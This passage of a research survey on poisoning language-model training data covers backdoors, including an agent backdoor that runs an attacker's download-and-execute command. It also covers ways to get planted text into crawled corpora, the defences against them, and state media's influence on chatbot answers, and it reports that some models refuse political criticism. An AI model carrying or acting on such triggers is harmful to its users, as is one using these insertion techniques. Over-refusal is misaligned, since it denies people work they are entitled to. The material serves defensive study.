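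The team then trained the language-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors faded slowly and at different speeds, although all of them had worked almost perfectly at the start. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but three cases were too few to reveal a pattern. In another run, the share of successful attacks fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

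Clean training left the backdoor weaker but more precise, and that precision helps the attacker. Just after poisoning, some models also switched language when they saw a string that merely resembled the trigger. This mostly stopped with further training, so a tester who guessed a nearly correct trigger would be less likely to notice anything.

Fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the attack's effect. When Llama was trained on all its poisoned examples first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

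The team also imitated safety training by showing poisoned models German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5, 100 such examples reduced language switching from a high level to below 30%, and in Pythia the switching almost disappeared. This was easier than what developers usually face, because the examples targeted the planted behaviour. Developers who do not know that a backdoor exists can only hope that general training removes it.

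Souly and colleagues did not put their 250-document gibberish backdoors through realistic post-training, and they list whether the backdoors would survive it as an open question. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a backdoor can survive, since theirs did with a million poisoned tokens, a little over twice the amount in the 250 documents, but their poisoned text imitated conversations. Research at Anthropic in 2024 found that safety training often left backdoors in place, especially in larger models, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning and not through a pretraining corpus.

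### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Because gibberish is a nuisance and a sudden switch to German is harmless, Souly and colleagues asked whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data. They mentioned AI agents, which take actions on a computer, as a case to study.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to train models to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents. Post-training was clean and had three stages: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for completing tasks.

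The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. They ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

| Poison rate of 0.1%, after all post-training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
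|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Unusual characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

On a single attempt, the figures for the largest model were 50.9% and 1.8%. Results varied between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the file path succeeded on between 24% and 84% of prompts, depending on the run. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

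All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same poison rate, so the rise from left to right can't come from more poisoned text. The rise fits what Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning. The experiment also shows that a backdoor planted only in pretraining can survive full post-training on clean data and cause real harm, which the earlier studies had not settled.

However, the 0.1% dose was 100 million tokens, or around half a million documents of the length the team used, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, they got no successes in any of five runs, with either trigger. With 2,500 documents, the best result was success on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. Shorter documents alone don't explain the difference, because those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced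 gibberish for Souly and colleagues.

It is less clear why this attack needs so much more poison. Running a particular command is probably harder to learn than producing nonsense, but the backdoor also had to survive post-training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The wording of the poison also made a large difference. In the largest model, the file-path trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time with one wording and 3.2% with another, both at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The low-dose results come from single training runs and are noisy. For example, 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500 in the largest model.

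The two experiments show that the claim "250 documents can poison any model" is far too strong. A small, fixed number of documents was enough to plant simple behaviour at the end of pretraining. Planting a harmful action that has to survive post-training takes many more, and it isn't yet known whether that number stays constant as the corpus grows.

### Larger models and the attacker's real obstacle

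The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while NVIDIA's largest Nemotron was trained on 20 trillion. Souly and colleagues also used at most about 40 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole Olmo 3 mix would get nearly 850 tokens per parameter, with much longer stretches of clean text between poisoned documents. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow.

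Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end of training.

Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and defenders can then inspect both the corpus and the finished model. This is reasonable, but defenders have to search billions of documents for a trigger they do not know.

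Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee one web page a place in the corpus could make that page longer. This argument may not hold, since the experiments used separate documents scattered through training, and the Pythia results suggest that a model learns less from bunched samples. But anyone can write 250 pages, and the hard part is getting them into the corpus. A filter that removes nine out of ten poisoned pages still lets 250 through if the attacker publishes 2,500.

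## What it would take to contaminate part or all of a corpus

An attacker who writes 250 poisoned pages still has to get them into the training data. If a text placed on the web has a probability *p* of ending up in a finished training corpus, called its inclusion probability, an attacker who needs *n* documents in the corpus has to publish about *n*/*p*. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the data. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could alter the data in the first place.

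### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines ten popular collections of images. The publishers usually release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone can buy such a domain and serve a different image to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. In a local test, replacing only 1,000 of them made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

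The team bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and recorded who requested them. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the collections for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none. One domain had a suspicious pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Text corpora built from Common Crawl don't have quite this weakness, because the archive keeps a copy of each page that a later owner of the domain can't change. Wikipedia has a different weakness. It publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and many developers train on them. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so a vandal could time an edit to land just before an article is copied. The snapshot would keep the edit even if editors undid it within minutes. From past edits, Carlini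 and colleagues estimated that well-timed vandalism could have reached 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They don't expect anyone to manage this across the whole encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. Wikipedia is also such a small part of a modern corpus that 6.5% of it would be less than 0.003% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix.

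The maintainers of six image collections responded by publishing a hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The team also added a hash check to the most widely used download tool. The check completely stops the attack for anyone who turns it on, but it also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably just changed size or format. Three collections released after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

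For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back to give editors time to correct it. A one-day delay would let editors undo about 90% of the bad edits they eventually catch, compared with 50% after five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

The US National Security Agency later adopted most of this advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and other agencies, recommends hashes for image lists and random or delayed snapshots for sites like Wikipedia. It gives much less advice for ordinary crawled pages, because there is no trusted original to compare them with and no editor to correct them. It calls filtering such data "a best-effort endeavor".

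### Comments on other people's pages

Most of a text corpus comes from crawled web pages, and many of those pages let strangers add text. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They took pages that Common Crawl had collected in late 2025 and replaced existing comments with their own text, so they didn't post anything on real websites. They then ran the altered pages through the published tools used to build the Olmo 3 corpus.

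Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts a page's main text kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. Rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of these pages, language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5% for the three together. The inclusion probability is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

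or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus.

The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. A comment already posted on a page that the crawler collects has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of reaching the corpus. In other respects, the estimate is too high. Only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, and the team could not see which sites delete spam before it appears. The calculation also includes only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and the archive's coverage is neither complete nor uniform, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a 2026 study of it.

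A planted comment's content hardly affects whether it gets through the filters. The filters score whole pages, so a comment passes if the article above it does. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, did not significantly improve their survival.

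Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents available for Olmo 3. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after cleaning, and because comments are much shorter than articles. If somebody commented on every page that has comments, and those pages survived cleaning as often as other pages do, about 2.4% of the documents in the corpus would contain a planted comment, but the comments would make up less than 0.1% of the tokens.

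The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens instead of 420,000, and matching the larger figure would take around 8,400 comments. By the 0.13% estimate, that means trying more than six million pages. Nobody has tested how many comments would be needed. The number could be much closer to 250 if what matters is how many separate times the trigger appears in training, or in the thousands if the model needs long stretches of the planted behaviour.

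### Why advertisements fail and rewriting only half works

Anyone can buy advertisements on other people's pages, but this probably won't get an attacker's text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

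The team then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text the crawler could not read. A few contained readable text, but it was all either Google's own suggested links or stray code, and none came from advertisers. This result covers ads that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner chooses and publishes like any other page.

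Some developers now have a language model rewrite part of their web text before training, which removes some kinds of poison almost completely. In one experiment, researchers planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | How often it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
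| A trigger followed by an exact repeat of the question | 1.0% |
| A trigger in a harmful request, followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is meant to remove odd strings while keeping the meaning, so it works well against an artificial trigger but badly against a lie. It would probably be less effective against a trigger made of ordinary words, such as the company name that Hu and colleagues used, though the experiment did not include one. Harsby's articles about Velmouth would mostly keep their meaning.

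### What planted preferences did to models

To find out whether such text changes a model, Graf and colleagues trained small models from scratch with a planted preference for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen company. They put 40 in the training data, repeated until they reached the intended poison rate, and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

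The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. Post-training used clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

| Model size (parameters) | Before post-training, 0.001% poison | Before post-training, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
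| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the preference was clear at every size. Even the lowest rate moved the largest model by 11 points. After post-training, little of it remained in the two largest models. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, an increase of two or three points could easily be noise.

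At the lowest poison rate, the effect of the poison before post-training grew with model size. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed rate the largest model got 20 times as much poison as the smallest, roughly 520,000 tokens against 26,000. We can't tell from this experiment whether the larger models learned from the poison more readily or were just trained on more of it.

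The poisoned answers in the table were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Plain text without speaker labels worked nearly as well before post-training, raising the largest model's score by 18.2 points, but after post-training that model scored 0.3 points below the clean model.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that planted preferences did survive post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A larger dose does not explain the disagreement, because this earlier study used only about a million tokens per comparison. In the later study, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 million tokens on a single pair of companies at the 0.1% rate. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the disagreement. On present evidence, it is unclear whether a preference planted in pretraining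 would last until a model reaches its users.

### Junk that crawlers have already collected

Some people who object to AI companies' use of their work now deliberately publish junk for crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed the output of three tools used for this. Poison Fountain serves fluent text and computer code that contain mistakes. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", endless mazes of generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time.

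In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different junk documents from three sites whose addresses people had shared on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's homemade maze, and 14 from Poison Fountain. Another 4,353 came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The Nepenthes maze can produce unlimited pages, but the crawler made only 511 copies from it, so generating more pages on one site evidently does not make a crawler take more of them.

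The team then searched for Nepenthes pages among the more than 443 million documents in FineWeb that came from two 2025 crawls. Those crawls had captured 36 pages of the maze, and one was in FineWeb. Its text was nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, but the language filter had classed it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is about what the team expected, because 3.0% of the archived maze pages had passed its reconstruction of FineWeb's filters.

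Common Crawl therefore already contains many more than 250 planted documents. They share no trigger and promote no common claim, and the team did not train a model on them, so this is evidence that planted documents can get into a corpus, but not that they would harm a model trained on it.

### What filters check

Filters remove most planted text and most ordinary web text. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's prose through rebuilt versions of the filters for three corpora. The prose survived at rates of 13.0% for FineWeb, 50.8% for C4, an older corpus, and 0.1% for DCLM, a stricter one. Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl survived at 8.7%, 15.3% and 0.2%. Only 28.1% of those pages were in English, which accounts for much of the difference. When a filter rejected the planted prose, it was usually because the prose looked like technical documentation, with too many words that contain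 no letters.

The filters barely kept out any of the poisoned code. They passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Three annotators found errors, such as faulty logic or a call to a function that does not exist, in 66.5% of a sample of the planted code and in 65.2% of the files that passed. Layout affected whether text passed far more than content did. When the team rebuilt the blogger's maze and changed one detail of its punctuation, the share that passed FineWeb's filters fell from 91.9% to 16.4%.

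The DCLM classifier, which was trained to recognise good writing, did no better. It rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose as worth keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The team also tested three sets of poisoned examples from earlier research, each known to affect a model. Each set passed the filters at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart's.

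Checking whether text is correct would be a more direct but harder defence. Developers can at least run code or check whether its functions exist. The obvious tool for checking prose is another language model, but six models given the annotators' criteria agreed only weakly to moderately with the annotators, who agreed almost perfectly with one another.

Developers can also use information about where text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, and comparing a page with earlier copies to find text that strangers have added. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could reach a large part of the web. These measures would not stop an attacker who owns the website.

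Against that attacker, Carlini and colleagues and the NSA suggest trusting only what many separate sites agree on. This would stop a lone false page, but it would help much less against Harsby, which can pay for many sites. It would also discard nearly everything written about a hamlet that has only twelve pages about it. The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, which is sound advice for contested facts, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean text did little to stop a backdoor.

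### From one subject to half the corpus

How much an attacker has to publish depends above all on the goal. Suppose honest text in a corpus comes to *T* = 15 trillion tokens, and the attacker adds articles of *L* = 500 tokens each, an assumed length of a bit under 400 words. For the poison to make up a share *r* of the finished corpus, the number of articles in it must be

*n* = *rT* / ((1 − *r*)*L*).

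This gives about 300 million articles for *r* = 1% and 30 billion for half the corpus. The table uses a pace of 3.6 million articles a year, the figure usually given for the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites.

| Goal | Documents needed in the corpus | Share of all tokens | Time at 3.6 million a year | Documents to publish if 1 in 26 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor (documents of 1,680 tokens) | 250 | 0.000003% | under an hour | 6,500 |
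| Majority on a subject with 10,000 honest pages | just over 10,000 | 0.00003% | about a day | 260,000 |
| 1% of the corpus | 300 million | 1% | 84 years | 7.9 billion |
| Half of the corpus | 30 billion | 50% | 8,300 years | 780 billion |

The second row assumes that all 10,000 honest pages give the same correct answer. If they disagree with one another, the attacker needs fewer.

The last column allows for cleaning, which left Ettinger and colleagues with about one in 26 of their web documents. If planted articles survived at the same rate, the attacker would have to publish 26 times as many. Contaminating half the corpus would then take three times as many documents as all the team's crawls contained. Only about a third of the documents that survived cleaning contributed text to the final Olmo 3 mix, or about one in 80 of the original web documents.

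The true multiplier could be quite different, because much of what the Olmo team removed was in other languages or was the same page crawled again, and neither applies to a new English article. Copied articles would be removed much more often than new ones. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites in which removing exact duplicates alone cut 786 million documents to 111 million.

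Writing hundreds of millions of different articles was infeasible before language models. The 84 years in the table reflect the pace of one real operation. At the $80 per 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues paid, 300 million articles would cost about $600,000 and 30 billion would cost $60 million, which many governments and companies could afford.

Getting crawlers to collect the planted articles would also be difficult. The 300 million articles would make up 14% of Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl, and 30 billion would fill almost 14 crawls of that size. Because the crawler favours well-connected sites, an attacker would need an enormous number of sites that other people link to, and somebody would very likely notice them.

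### Who could reach each scale

One person with modest skills could publish a few thousand pages, which may be enough to plant a simple backdoor or a falsehood about a topic hardly anyone has written about, though either might not survive in a large commercial model. The same person could also have afforded the $60 attack on the image collections.

An organised campaign can target a subject with thousands of truthful pages. At the Pravda network's pace, publishing the 260,000 articles in the table would take less than a month. A public relations firm could use a language model to write them for about $500, but would spend far more on websites that crawlers visit.

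Even states seem unable to supply 1% of the English web by publishing news. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that those countries' state media together supplied between 0.19% and 0.6% of the English pages in FineWeb, depending on the year. These outlets include the BBC and other independent broadcasters, so the share under government control is smaller. State media's share is much larger in languages with little text, at 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. If a language has only a billion tokens of honest text, 20,000 articles are enough to make up 1% of its corpus, and two million are enough to make up half.

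Corrupting half of a large English corpus is realistic only for the developer or someone with access to its systems. The developer doesn't need to publish anything or get past a crawler, since it writes the filters, decides how often to repeat each source, and can replace any text. Its data suppliers have some of the same power. The company that generated synthetic text for the Arcee models produced more text than the whole Olmo 3 mix contains, and a bias in the model that did the rewriting could have affected all of it.

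## State-controlled news in training data

A government's news outlets may supply well under 1% of the web but much of a model's training data about that government. China is the best-documented case. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed Chinese state news from an open training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots in five studies. In a sixth, they looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries. They acknowledge that each study alone has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

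### Scripted news in an open corpus

China's central government sometimes writes news text and directs newspapers to print it. In earlier research, members of the team had identified 530,694 newspaper articles that appeared to follow such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the whole collection "state-coordinated media".

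The team then searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl that has nearly 190 million Chinese documents. Software scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 according to how many five-word sequences they shared, and a score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check the cut-off. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% shared text because one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that 95% did.

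About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The overall share is small because most documents are not about politics. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, 1,640 would match at the overall rate. If only 1,000 documents in the corpus mention a certain leader, and 240 of them match, then 24% of the documents about that leader contain state-coordinated text. On a yes/no question, a coordinated block of that size could make the false answer more common than the true one if the remaining sources were right only 60% of the time.

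Li and colleagues, who collected state media from 136 countries, found a similar imbalance in English-language news about Crimea. They compared 215,984 articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most of ten Crimean topics, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements. In the two countries' own languages, the coverage was much more even. (These are shares of the two countries' state news, not of everything on the web about Crimea.)

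Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX had the address of a known government or news website. The sites with the most matches included a biotech company's website and a site for reading fiction. Few of the documents were complete reprints, and most shared only some passages with the state-coordinated articles. Waight and colleagues think crawlers sometimes collect newspapers that have to print the scripts, but more often pick up official wording that has spread across the Chinese web.

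Counting official outlets would therefore miss most of the text written by the state. Li and colleagues searched a different corpus by web address and found that state media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. A developer who blocked every state outlet would still train on a lot of state-written text.

Waight and colleagues also report that documents matching state media outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts passages copied from state media anywhere on the web but counts only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

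### Text that censorship removes

Censorship changes a corpus without adding anything to it. Suppose 100 web pages discuss a minister: 20 repeat an official script, 50 are neutral and 30 are critical. If censors delete 25 of the critical pages, 75 pages remain. The critical share falls from 30% to about 7%, and the official script's share rises from 20% to about 27%.

A search for matching text can't detect deleted pages or criticism that people decided not to write. Waight and colleagues say they measured only some of the state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects, so the 1.64% figure probably understates the government's influence on the corpus.

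Independent text can also disappear because its publishers withdraw it. Li and colleagues divided the state media in English FineWeb into government-controlled outlets and publicly funded but editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after late 2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in independent pages to publishers blocking crawlers.

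The size of the increase depends on how researchers classify the outlets. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and the label for the agency that runs Voice of America changed from "independent" to "controlled" in 2025. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could reproduce state-coordinated text. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the original text.

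Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. The team accepted answers in which up to 40% of the characters differed from the original. One accepted answer changed developing countries' wish to preserve their independence into a wish to preserve their unique culture. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates.

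In a sample of 9.5 million web documents, the team found that only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. This makes it less likely that official phrases are easier to guess simply because there is only one natural way to finish them.

A model could also have learned a stock phrase without being trained on any state newspaper, since official wording appears all over the Chinese web. The team therefore tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too. This is good evidence that the companies' training data included state-coordinated text, but it does not show how much.

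### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text, using up to 64,000 examples of each, and then gave every copy the same post-training, mostly in English. They asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than that of a copy without the extra Chinese text.

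| Chinese text added | How the team chose it | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | Articles that followed a government script | No, it is a democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | Unscripted articles matched by topic, year and length | No, its system is a hybrid |
| General web text | CulturaX documents of similar length, without state-coordinated passages | Yes, under the Communist Party's leadership |

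After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training used no more than about 3.3 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues needed a similar amount to plant a single false fact in a larger model.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Even the web-text model did not reliably criticise the government. When asked whether China's local elections were fair, it answered that they were and that China had a multi-party system. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted articles on similar topics, which suggests that the government's wording matters as well as the subject.

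Unlike in ordinary pretraining, the last stage of pretraining for each copy of the model used only one kind of text, and models tend to be influenced most by recent training data. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the effect. The team got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but describes the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism rather than an imitation of how companies train.

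The effect also depended on the language of the question. Scripted news in simplified Chinese changed answers most in Chinese, both simplified and traditional, then in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Answers in English changed less. Traditional Chinese and Japanese share many tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of news, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

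### The same question in Chinese and English

The team tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. It asked the model political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other subjects.

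In a larger test, language models judged the answers. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A check against human judgments gave similar results. Several models' answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

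These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. An answer can be more favourable than its English counterpart and still be critical. It can also be more accurate, since the English answer may not be neutral. The test measures which way answers lean, and many of its questions, such as whether a leader did more good than harm, have no agreed answer.

The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with questions from real people. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese.

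People do not often ask chatbots about Chinese politics, at least in WildChat. From a hand-checked sample, the team estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations began with the subject. Almost half of these requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% were for information or an opinion. A person who asks for an essay may pass the model's slant on to other readers.

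### Tone, patriotism and post-training

Answers about other subjects were not more favourable in Chinese, so the lean probably doesn't come from Chinese being a more polite or positive language in general. People who write in Chinese may instead be sincerely warmer towards China. The Llama experiment suggests that this explains some of the lean, because even web text without scripted passages had an effect. However, the experiment can't separate sincere opinion from the effects of censorship, because the same censors had shaped that web text.

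Choices in post-training are harder to rule out. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test in which the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand or Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against doing so. Two other models refused none of the requests, so developers' choices affect how often a model refuses.

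That kind of caution could make a model's answers more favorable to a government even if its training data contained no state news. But it would explain the gap between languages only if it were stronger in Chinese. Post-training may also contribute if a company does most of it in English, because a lean the model learned from Chinese text could then remain largely uncorrected. That would fit the weaker effect the team found after post-training in Chinese. Only the companies could settle this, by testing their models before and after post-training.

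For DeepSeek, a Chinese developer subject to Chinese regulation, training data seems even less likely to be the whole explanation. Waight and colleagues found its R1 model more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in both languages. Other researchers disagree about how language affects DeepSeek. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) reports that, when asked in Chinese, R1 gave about 1.5 times as many answers containing Chinese propaganda as an OpenAI model, but that the gap disappeared in English. On questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found DeepSeek more biased in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what the training data alone would predict. It suggests deliberate tuning for foreign audiences as a speculative explanation. The results may differ because the teams asked different questions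 and counted different things as bias.

### Thirty-seven other countries

If control of the press affects models through the text they learn from, the pattern should also appear outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government could influence much of the text in that language. They used 4,941 prompts to ask four models about each country's institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with a press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders.

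Compared with answers in English, answers in a country's national language were more favourable to those in power the less free its press was. The countries with the least press freedom included Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Türkiye. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

English-language writers might be harder on authoritarian governments, which would produce the same pattern even if writing in the other languages were unbiased. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern remained, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the reference. They also asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, and the relationship with press freedom generally disappeared. The models therefore do not seem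 to favour every government when answering in the languages of less free countries, although they did favour China in some of those languages.

The result is a correlation. Only ten of the 37 countries were in the two worst categories for press freedom, and countries with little press freedom may differ in many other ways, including how much of their public writing is online. The Chinese studies make state control the more likely explanation, but nobody has repeated the training experiment for Turkmen or Vietnamese.

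### Newer models and an objection

The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared. It had spent almost a year and a half in review, according to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers. So they reran the analyses on newer models and added DeepSeek models and xAI's Grok. The relationship with press freedom held across 38 countries with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, and the researchers report that their other findings also held.

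*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the 20-word phrases. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so this does not necessarily mean that companies now train on more state media. But the newer models reproduce the state-coordinated phrases more often than ordinary web text, which suggests that companies have not filtered out the official wording.

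There has been little published criticism so far. One blog post, flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs*, objects that everything the paper applies to Chinese propaganda also applies to official American narratives in English. Waight and colleagues would probably agree in part, because they write that companies, religious groups and other large institutions could influence models in the same way. The objection does identify a limit of their method, which is that comparing languages can reveal a bias in Chinese relative to English but can't detect one that both share or measure how far English is from neutral.

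### Bias or poisoning

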